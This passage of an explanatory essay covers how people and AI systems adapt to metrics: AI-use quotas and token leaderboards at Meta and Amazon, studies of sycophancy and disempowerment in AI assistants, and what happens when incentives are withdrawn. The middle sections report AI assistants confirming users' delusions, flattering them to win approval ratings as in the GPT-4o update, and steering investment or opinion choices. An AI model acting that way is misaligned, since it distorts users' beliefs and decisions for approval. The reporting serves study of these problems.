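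Contributors may have divided their work into pieces that suit an automatic reviewer, or lost interest in writing for one. Xu and colleagues suggest explanations of both kinds but did not ask contributors about their motives. Smaller pull requests are also easier for humans to check, and a maintainer in the study asked a contributor to split up a sprawling one, so part of the change may be an improvement. The growth in automated contributions does not show AI replacing volunteers, since most of the bots followed fixed rules for routine maintenance.

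Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the AI reviewer, and those who did may have run projects where automation was already increasing. Still, the later fall in human contributions shows that short experiments can mislead, because a study that stopped after one month would have found that the AI reviewer encouraged people to contribute.

### Quotas for using AI

Workers also adapt when their employer observes their AI use. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), people did 50 rounds of an image task and could adopt an AI's recommendation. They relied on it 30.5% of the time when they had no reason to worry about being watched, and 14% less when a human-resources specialist could see their AI use. They apparently feared that relying on AI would look bad.

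An employer can produce the opposite response with a quota. *When Less Is More* (2026) studies a medical-device company that gave an AI assistant to roughly 5,000 office and other non-production staff. Hardly anyone used it, so the company required at least 200 queries a month and fined those who fell short. Of the employees who then used the assistant at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220.

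If people had been asking questions because they wanted the answers, their totals would have varied much more. Usage also fell when the company lowered the target, as we would expect if many queries served only to avoid a fine. But only 14.8% of employees had tried the assistant before the quota, so the quota did get many people to try something they might have found useful.

### Token leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

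In 2026 several technology companies ranked their employees by how much AI they used. They counted tokens, the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. Companies pay for AI by the token, so a token count measures what an employee's AI use costs, not what it achieves. Employees called driving up the count "tokenmaxxing".

An employee at Meta built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked AI use by more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leading user averaged 281 billion tokens, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices.

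Meta's managers had encouraged heavy use of AI. Its chief people officer had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. "Keep doing it. No limit," he said. Bosworth may have been right about that engineer, but another engineer who used as many tokens would not necessarily achieve as much.

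Engineers who spoke anonymously to Gergely for *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, described a lot of waste. Those at Meta said colleagues left AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, running for little or no result. An engineer at Microsoft admitted asking AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build prototypes the engineer intended to throw away. At Salesforce, where a tool showed developers the minimum they were expected to spend, they looked up their colleagues' figures and aimed slightly above the average.

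The news site The Information reported on the Meta leaderboard on 6 April 2026, and it was gone two days later. A notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason. Meta told Fortune that the employee had removed it "at their discretion" and that the company had not asked them to. It is unclear how long the leaderboard had existed, though IBTimes UK's *Meta Engineer Burned $500K a Month on AI Tokens* mentions a claim that it had been running since March.

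Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it tracked token use on internal leaderboards. On 12 May the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores* reported that employees were giving AI agents pointless work. The Miami Herald reported that the best-known leaderboard, KiroRank, closed on 29 May. Amazon's public and internal statements differ from what employees told reporters anonymously.

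| Question | Amazon's statements | Anonymous employees' accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did staff use the agents for? | Automating repetitive tasks | Partly for unnecessary tasks that raised their token counts |
| Did token counts affect performance reviews? | No | Managers watched the figures, and one employee heard in a review that they used AI too little |
| Why did KiroRank close? | It had done its job of making staff aware of AI | It was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste |

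The employees' explanation for the closure has some support from management. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, reportedly told staff that the leaderboard had raised costs because people padded their token use, and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" (HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*). A company spokesperson said that employees had built KiroRank as a beta project and that it was never "a formal or approved tool". Amazon and Meta both described their leaderboards as something employees did on their own, although managers at both companies had been asking for more AI use.

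Companies seem to have lost their enthusiasm for token leaderboards mainly because of the expense. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta and AT&T were also capping use by mid-June. A company can decide on its own to close a token leaderboard and saves money almost immediately, whereas a law school that gives up on its ranking may lose applicants.

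Amazon replaced the token count with "normalised deployments", a metric meant to track how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, kept its count but renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard". Its head of engineering told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are doing with AI, and that the company cuts off users whose spending spikes unusually until they confirm that the spike was deliberate. This is the company's own account, but people would plausibly waste fewer tokens if they might have to explain their use.

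### What employees wanted from a high score

The engineer at Microsoft knew that the extra tokens were useless, but wanted to avoid looking like someone who uses too little AI. The engineer gamed the measure for an ordinary goal, keeping a job. Much of the inflated AI use at Meta and Amazon probably had similar motives, even though Amazon had told its staff that the numbers would not count in their reviews. Like the job applicants, employees responded more to what they believed about the assessment than to what the organization said about it.

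There are also a few signs of something closer to value capture. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that the Amazon employee who had been criticised in a review began inflating their AI use because of the criticism, but then called maximizing it "the most fun I've had at work". Another employee said that many of the comments under the closure announcement asked for the leaderboard back. These reactions seem to fit Nguyen's account of why a clear score is appealing in a job where success is otherwise unclear. But people can miss a game without having treated its points as the purpose of their work, and the employee who enjoyed it openly described it as gaming the system.

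Amazon's 80% target changed what the company officially pursued, and it made AI use an end that an optimizer can measure. Some managers may have wanted more use for good reasons. Gil Luria, a financial analyst who thought Amazon's incentive was unhealthy, still said that most people won't try something new without one (Roytburg 2026, *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). One Meta engineer suspected, without proof, that the company wanted the extra activity as training data for its next model. If so, use itself was the goal, and the token count wasn't meant as a proxy for productivity.

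Token counts kept some influence after the leaderboards closed. According to reports cited in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), Meta reduced the role of token use in employee evaluations only in September, and Amazon told engineers in an October memo to be more selective about using AI. The memo came five months after KiroRank closed, so some of the habits KiroRank encouraged may have outlasted it. But engineers had many other reasons to use AI heavily by then, and nobody has published figures that would separate KiroRank's effect from the effect of those other reasons.

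## Studies of AI assistants and their users' judgements

AI assistants are also scored, often by their users. Most chatbots let users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down after an answer, and developers can use those clicks to train the next version or to choose between versions. Here a machine adapts to the metric, and the users who rate it may change as a result.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

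*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the team had reasons both to understate and to overstate the problem.

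They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment, against her own values. It could also write a public comment for her that does not express her position. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert does not count unless it makes her beliefs, value judgements or actions fail in one of these ways.

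Transcripts rarely show what a person values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The table summarises the top two levels.

| What the conversation could distort | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |
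| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI for moral verdicts, such as whether she is a good person | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |
| Actions | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the rest. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 0.01%.

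Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%), followed by society and culture, and health (about 5% each). Software development made up about 40% of use, but fewer than 1% of those conversations had such potential. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with the user and seldom by inventing facts. In some severe cases, it told users they were right to believe that they were under surveillance or that they were prophets.

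These rates are rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the grading model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but one level is the difference between mild and moderate. Small errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the grading model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two-thirds of the reported figure. The screening model also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the reported rates too low.

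Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The researchers found no case in which a user's value judgements had demonstrably shifted away from her values, which is the outcome closest to value capture. This is only weak evidence that such shifts don't happen, because the researchers could detect one only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and someone who has absorbed an assistant's values has no particular reason to mention it. Delegation can also serve a person's values. A user who asks for the exact words of a difficult letter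 may be avoiding a decision, or she may want help saying something she has meant for years, and the transcript may not show which.

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models but took several months. The people giving ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models made fewer basic mistakes, users would have complained about them less, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

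### When approval becomes the target

Users gave these rated conversations a thumbs-up more often than average when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. They also did so when they had apparently adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when users had acted or judged against their own values, but this is to be expected, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

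This matters mainly if developers train on the ratings rather than only reading them. Training on them could start a loop in which users reward agreeable answers, the assistant becomes more agreeable, and its agreement shifts users' judgement, perhaps including their judgement of what a good answer is. Researchers have observed parts of this loop separately, but none of the studies here follows the same users through all of it.

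Experimental evidence suggests that users reward agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. The instructions may have changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have been reacting to its tone. They also rated the most flattering version no higher than the ordinary one, which suggests a limit to how much flattery users reward.

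The best-known case of an assistant learning to seek approval is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update, released on 25 April 2025, made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and it said, in a explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but good ratings in trials with users persuaded OpenAI to release it. Users then complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. People could therefore still correct the problem, at least when it was this obvious.

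It is less clear that approval is the main source of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how it could be. If the people comparing answers favour those that accept the user's premise, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement, and further training then amplifies the bias. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large sets of such comparisons. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap depended on who was choosing. It was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by ordinary chatbot users, but slightly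 negative in one that sampled people across five countries to capture diverse values.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, and the training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Such results depend partly on how sycophancy is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model changes its answer does not separate the force of the user's claim from how firmly the model held its original answer.

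Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a system that predicts how much people will like an answer. They wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and selected those the model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The model therefore did not reproduce the bias in the raw thumbs data, nor did it substantially reduce such answers.

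Evidence on whether agreement changes users' judgement is mixed too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair it. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, by contrast, people changed their opinions in 36% to 39% of discussions whichever version they talked to. People may be easier to sway about their own quarrels, where they want to be in the right, than about topics such as plastic bags or a four-day week.

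Some users notice the flattery and resist it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks. If they also stop rating its answers, a larger share of the ratings will come from people who like being agreed with.

### Personalized advice about three stocks

An assistant can also influence people without this showing in how much they approve of it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American adults with investing experience to rank three anonymized drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with an AI, and then rank them again. Any order was defensible. The researchers gave the AI one of the six possible rankings to argue for, regardless of what the participant thought.

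The AI used the same facts about the companies for all participants, but for half of them it tied its arguments to details such as their job, income, household and values. The table compares the two groups.

| Outcome | Without personal details | With personal details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
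| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Trusted its performance (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Would return to it (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

The researchers added up how many places each company in a person's ranking was from its position in the AI's ranking, before and after the conversation, and measured movement as the change in this total. If the AI argues for A, B, C, someone who starts with B, A, C is 2 places away, so adopting the AI's order counts as a movement of 2. The largest possible distance is 4.

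The AI's use of personal details changed people's rankings but had no detectable effect on how they rated its quality, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness. Participants noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced. Those who had disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they rated its advice as less correct. The researchers separately varied whether the AI's conversational style matched the participant's personality, and this had no clear effect on decisions.

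A developer who tracked only satisfaction and trust would therefore have missed the influence. But participants had no money at stake, and the effect was narrower than the rankings suggest. Their stated likelihood of investing in the company the AI favoured rose by about 16 points out of 100 without personal details and 17.5 with them, not a significant difference. The tailored arguments may also have helped some people work out which company suited their circumstances. The experiment changed how people judged the means to a goal, but there is no sign that it changed what they wanted from their investments.

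### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions on social issues are closer to values than stock rankings are. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an AI writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

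Sterling Williams-Ceci and her colleagues confirmed the effect in two later experiments with 2,582 people in all, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions as people wrote about social issues, and the attitudes they expressed afterwards moved towards the assistant's position. Rahman and colleagues note that warning people about the bias did not remove the effect.

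*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less for coming up with their own ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

It is not yet known whether the change in attitudes lasts. In 2023 AIhub reported that the team behind the first experiment was looking into this, but the main result of the later experiments also comes from a survey taken after the writing task. A withdrawal test would survey the same people again after some weeks of writing without the assistant. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of study, cited by Rahman and colleagues, in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that tailored its replies to them. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted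 for two months. Conversations with an AI can therefore have lasting effects on people's beliefs, which in that study became more accurate.

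## What happens when a metric is withdrawn or refused

Evidence is better on what people do after a payment, fine or target ends than on what they think after giving up an AI assistant. For more than 50 years, psychologists have paid people to do enjoyable things and then stopped paying them, and governments sometimes abolish a bonus that thousands of professionals have worked under for years. Both can serve as withdrawal tests.

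### Motivation after a payment ends

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave students a three-dimensional puzzle called SOMA and paid some of them $1 for each puzzle they finished in time. In experiments of this kind, researchers later stop paying, let participants do as they like, and record how much they continue the activity. They compare this with how much people who were never paid continue it. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies of how rewards affect interest. The table gives the average differences from the unrewarded groups, in standard deviations.

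| Reward | Activity in free time | Interest that people reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for doing the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Payment for completing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Payment for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the results follow a bell curve, a difference of −0.40 means that the average paid participant did less of the activity than about 66% of the unpaid ones. Participants' reported interest changed much less than their behaviour, and the two were only loosely correlated (0.35 on average). An interviewer who asked participants whether payment had affected their interest could easily have missed the change.

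The largest loss, about 0.9 standard deviations, occurred when people could earn more by performing better and then fell short of the top payment. Rankings and many bonus schemes put most people in this position, since few can come first. But the comparison groups in those studies received no feedback on their performance. In three studies that gave both groups the same negative feedback, paying one group made no further difference, so the feedback may have caused most of the loss.

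Critics have disputed for decades that rewards generally reduce intrinsic motivation. Their meta-analysis, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, found that rewards are not harmful in general and that people do more of a dull task in their free time after being rewarded for it. Part of the dispute is about which tasks belong in the average. In 11 studies that compared interesting and dull tasks directly, Deci and colleagues found a large loss of motivation on interesting tasks (−0.68) and no significant change on dull ones. A separate problem, raised in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, is that nearly all this research uses simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, often with young children.

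A newer meta-analysis, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), confirmed the laboratory effect on behaviour but found little effect in people's own reports. Across 42 samples of employees, it found no significant overall relationship between performance-based pay and interest in the work, and a slightly negative one (a correlation of −0.10) where employees experienced the pay mainly as control. These workplace studies don't test withdrawal, because they only compared employees with one another while the pay was still in force.

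Field studies that did follow people after a reward ended are more reassuring. Oleg Urminsky, a marketing professor at the Chicago Booth business school, describes 18 of them in an essay for the school. They covered areas including education, smoking, exercise and work, and none left people worse off than if they had never been paid. In Dallas, for example, the economist Roland Fryer paid seven- and eight-year-olds $2 for each book they read and passed a quiz on. Their reading comprehension improved, but about half of the gain disappeared after the payments stopped.

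Urminsky and Indranil Goswami tried to explain why laboratory and field studies get different results. They had people choose repeatedly between a 30-second maths problem and a 30-second video, and for one round they paid half of them 5 cents for each problem solved. Just after the payments ended, these people chose maths less often than those who had never been paid. By the third choice after that, the gap had almost closed, and later they did more maths than the others, even though they were no longer paid. The initial drop disappeared when people were given an easy break or higher pay. If the controlling effect of money had caused the drop, higher pay should have made it larger. The researchers think people just wanted a rest. Their article, *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Postreward Task Engagement*, concludes that the temporary payment had a strongly positive effect overall.

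Tiredness can't explain everything in the older studies, though. When researchers tested children more than a week after the reward, the loss was about 0.5 standard deviations, slightly larger than in studies that tested them immediately. No adult studies in the meta-analysis waited that long. Rewards may do more lasting harm to a child's pleasure in drawing than to an adult's willingness to do sums.

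Neither side has found much evidence that people develop a lasting desire for whatever earned the reward. The laboratory studies mostly show lost interest, and the field studies show either no lasting effect or a modest gain, which could come from practice. If this carries over to work, a teacher whose test-score bonus ends is more likely to lose a little of her enjoyment of teaching than to keep drilling pupils because she has come to love high scores. This extrapolates a long way from puzzles, and the studies are weak evidence about metrics that people live with for years.

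### A fine that parents kept paying attention to after it ended

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a case in which parents' behaviour did not return to its earlier level after a fine was withdrawn. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay with any child not collected by 4 p.m. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents more than ten minutes late. The centres removed the fine at the start of week 17 without giving a reason. The table shows the average number of late arrivals at each centre per week, calculated from the published figures.

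| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract did not say what a centre would do about lateness, so parents thought a strict manager might expel a child whose parents took advantage. When the manager announced a small fine, they concluded that this was the worst she would do. They still believed this after she dropped the fine, so they had no reason to hurry again.

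The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents may have regarded the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine made her time look like a service with a price, and it still looked like one when the price fell to zero. In a related experiment, small payments had a similar effect. People who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people who weren't offered payment per answer.

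The data fit both explanations, so Gneezy and Rustichini could not choose between them. Under the first, parents still wanted the same things and had only learned something about the manager. Under the second, they lost a reason to be punctual, which is closer to a change in motives, but they did not adopt a new goal. A withdrawal test that treated persistent behaviour as proof of changed values would therefore be wrong under the first explanation and perhaps under the second.

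The finding also needs more replication than it has had. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design with ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again and was higher in the three weeks after the fine than during it. Families who had often been late before the fine increased their lateness the most, so the main effect was on people who already wanted the extra time. But this was a short follow-up by the same researchers. Later survey experiments on Mechanical Turk, which asked people how they would act in a similar day-care centre or when filing taxes, found the opposite. Fines reduced bad behaviour, and answers returned to their starting point when the fine ended. People may act differently in a real situation from how they say they would, so the surveys weaken the original result without overturning it.

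### British family doctors after their bonuses stopped

A larger test began in April 2004, when the British health service started paying family doctors for meeting targets under its Quality and Outcomes Framework. The scheme started with more than 150 indicators, such as whether a practice had checked the feet of its diabetic patients, and they determined between a fifth and a quarter of a practice's income. The health service dropped many of the indicators in 2014, and Scotland abolished all the payments in 2016. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of what happened when the payments were introduced and when they were withdrawn.

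One year after payments began, the median indicator of recorded quality of care was 6.1 percentage points above the level predicted from earlier trends, but after three years the difference was only 0.7 points. Within a year of payments ending, recorded quality fell to 10.7 points below the predicted level. The table gives the median differences after three years.

| What the indicator recorded | After payments began | After payments ended |
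| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple checks, such as measuring blood pressure | +0.6 points | −18.0 points |
| Complex checks, such as screening diabetics' eyes | +10.1 points | −46.1 points |
| Results, such as controlled blood pressure | −0.7 points | −12.7 points |
| Treatments and immunisations | +3.2 points | −2.8 points |

The two columns cover different sets of indicators, so they cannot show exactly how much of each gain disappeared. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both, the median gain after three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9.

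Most practices did not keep up the measured work once the bonuses stopped, even after as long as a decade of receiving them. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases against lasting goal drift, at least towards the numbers themselves. Doctors presumably wanted to keep their diabetic patients healthy both before 2004 and in 2017, and the payments affected which parts of that work they did or recorded.

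In the data, a doctor who still examines feet but stops recording the results looks the same as one who has stopped examining feet. Ho and colleagues warn that changes in care are difficult to separate from changes in recording, both when payments begin and when they end. Treatments fell least, and prescriptions leave a record with or without the payments, which suggests that much of the fall elsewhere was in record-keeping. But if some of the fall was real, abolishing the metric did harm, because patients lost screening that might have saved a foot or an eye.

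It is also odd that the losses exceeded the gains. The kind of lost interest that Deci studied could explain this, but practices could also have concluded that the health service thought a check unimportant once it stopped paying for it. A practice that had used its bonus to employ a nurse might also have been unable to afford her any longer, however much the doctors valued her work.

### China's order to stop rewarding indexed papers

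The British health service controlled both the indicators and the payments, so it could end them together. China's government has had more trouble with a metric that it largely created. In the 1990s Nanjing University began judging research by the number of papers in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a commercial database of selected journals, and then rose to the top of China's university rankings. Other universities copied it. *China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) describes how SCI papers became a requirement for doctoral degrees, jobs, promotions and grants. Universities also paid cash for them, in some cases up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000) per paper.

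The system helped China become the world's largest producer of scientific papers, and many Chinese academics thought counting was fairer than peer review, which they suspected of favouring seniority and personal connections. But it also had drawbacks. Chinese papers accounted for 24% of the world's retractions in 2020, more than their share of publications, and researchers in some fields almost stopped writing for Chinese journals.

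Several official bodies told universities in 2018 not to misuse such indicators, with little result. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Chinese scientists used an American journal, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, to report early evidence that the virus spread between people. Local health workers learned of it from the journal, and the public was furious. In February 2020 the ministries of education and of science issued two orders that banned cash awards for individual papers, told institutions to rely less on SCI counts, and required researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals.

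Shu and colleagues studied roughly the next 18 months. The ministries had left the details to the provinces. Of the 31 provincial-level governments, 15 only passed on the two orders, while the other 16 issued their own documents, which repeated the ministries' principles and offered no alternative to the SCI. Some universities stopped giving staff cash for each SCI paper and instead awarded points that they could convert into salary at the end of the year. Meanwhile, the education ministry kept using publication and citation indicators to select universities for its elite programme.

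Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, but that total is weak evidence about the reform's effect because many of those papers were under way well before February. China's output has kept growing since, but so have its research budgets, and totals don't show whether researchers chose different topics or journals. The incentives survived in another form, which is better evidence about the reform's effect.

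Shu and colleagues argue that for some Chinese institutions and scholars, the purpose of research is now to improve their indicators rather than to advance knowledge. The failed reform is not evidence for this claim, though it may be true, because a chemist whose salary still depends on SCI points has the same reason to collect them as before, whatever she thinks research is for. British academics changed their habits each time their research assessment changed its criteria, and Chinese academics might have done the same if their own criteria had really changed.

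### Law schools that stopped sending data to U.S. News

Law school deans had complained about the U.S. News ranking for decades. On 16 November 2022, Yale and Harvard law schools announced that they would stop supplying data for it. Berkeley, Columbia, Georgetown and Stanford followed within days, and more than 40 schools had joined them by early 2023. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the ranking formula discouraged schools from supporting graduates who took public-interest jobs and from giving need-based aid.

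Most law schools, including Chicago and Cornell, kept taking part in the U.S. News ranking. Cornell's dean also had objections to it, but he thought leaving would achieve little because the magazine would rank the school anyway. U.S. News did rank the schools that left, using the admissions, employment and bar-exam results that law schools must publish to keep their accreditation. It used those figures for every school and dropped measures that depended on the schools' private data. Yale, which had always come first, tied with Stanford for first place in the next ranking, in 2023.

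The boycott therefore did not test what happens when a ranking is withdrawn. The schools withheld data, but applicants, employers and alumni could still look up their rank. Yale also had unusually little to lose, because it was well known long before 1990. A school in the middle of the list could not assume that its applicants would overlook a fall, and if it left while its rivals stayed, it would lose whatever influence it had over how the magazine described it.

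The schools that withdrew did get the formula changed, and the new weights also applied to the schools that stayed. U.S. News cut the weight on admission test scores from 11.25% to 5% and on undergraduate grades from 8.75% to 4%, and raised the weight on employment from 14% to 33%. It also began giving full credit for long-term jobs that schools fund for their own graduates, which met one of Yale's main complaints. These changes probably made the ranking more useful to applicants, who care more about finding work than about their classmates' scores. They also increased the reward for inflating employment figures, and one of the tricks Whitman listed in 2002 was paying one's own graduates.

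It is harder to tell whether the boycott changed admissions or scholarships. The new weights apply to every school, so no comparison group kept the old ones, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, which changed how all the schools choose students. A school may still spend heavily on scholarships for high scorers because its staff have come to see high scores as what makes a good class. But it may also do so because a weight of 5% can still move it past rivals with nearly the same total, or because its dean believes that law firms notice the scores. A useful study would compare how merit aid changed after the new weights took effect at schools whose rank had depended on test scores and at other schools.

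### Two institutions that left on their own

Reed College, in Oregon, stopped cooperating with U.S. News in 1995, without dozens of other institutions joining it. The magazine kept ranking Reed and put it in the bottom quarter of its category the following year. Ten years later Reed's president, Colin Diver, wrote that applications had risen by 27% since the college left and that its new students were stronger. Diver had reason to defend the decision, and applications to selective colleges were rising generally. Still, if a poor rank had been ruinous, Reed would have struggled to hide the damage for so long. Reed is small and has a distinctive reputation, and students who want what it offers may not care much about its rank.

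Utrecht University, in the Netherlands, went further by changing its own criteria for hiring and promotion. In 2021 it announced that it would stop using journal impact factors, which measure how often a journal's papers are cited. About 170 Dutch academics protested that judgements would become more arbitrary and that young researchers would suffer abroad, where employers still looked at impact factors. Two years later Utrecht stopped supplying data to the Times Higher Education world ranking and disappeared from it. The Shanghai ranking, which relies on public records, still includes Utrecht.

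The academics who complained about employers abroad identified a real limit on what one university can do. Even if Utrecht ignores impact factors when it promotes a biologist, a university in another country may still use them when she applies for a job there. She therefore has a reason to keep choosing journals by impact factor, even if she agrees with the reform.

### Why behaviour can outlast a metric

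Suppose a Chinese university really abolished its points, and five years later its chemists were still sending nearly all their papers to SCI journals. They may have come to value those journals for their own sake, or they may continue simply because they know how to write for them and changing would take effort. Such habits are hard to tell from changed beliefs, as Bentley's chess players illustrate.

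The staff may also have changed. A university that has spent 20 years hiring people for their SCI papers will employ many who always liked publishing that way, and it may have turned away those who preferred writing for a Chinese audience.

If the university has already paid to set up an office that edits papers into fluent English, using it costs little more than leaving it empty, so publishing abroad remains easier than it was before the points existed. Other metrics also usually remain in place. The chemist's grant reviewers, a foreign employer and the world rankings may all still count SCI papers, in which case the university has removed only one of several rewards.

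To show that the chemists' values had changed, researchers would need to follow the same people, check that no other reward remained, give them an easy way to do something else, and wait long enough for habits to fade. None of the cases here meets all these conditions. The case of the British doctors comes closest, and their behaviour did not persist.

A return to old behaviour can also mislead. If a practice stops screening because it can no longer pay its nurse, the doctors may still care about screening more than they did in 2004. The withdrawal test works best when people still have the time and money to act on what they want after the metric is removed.

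### Who can refuse and who can reverse

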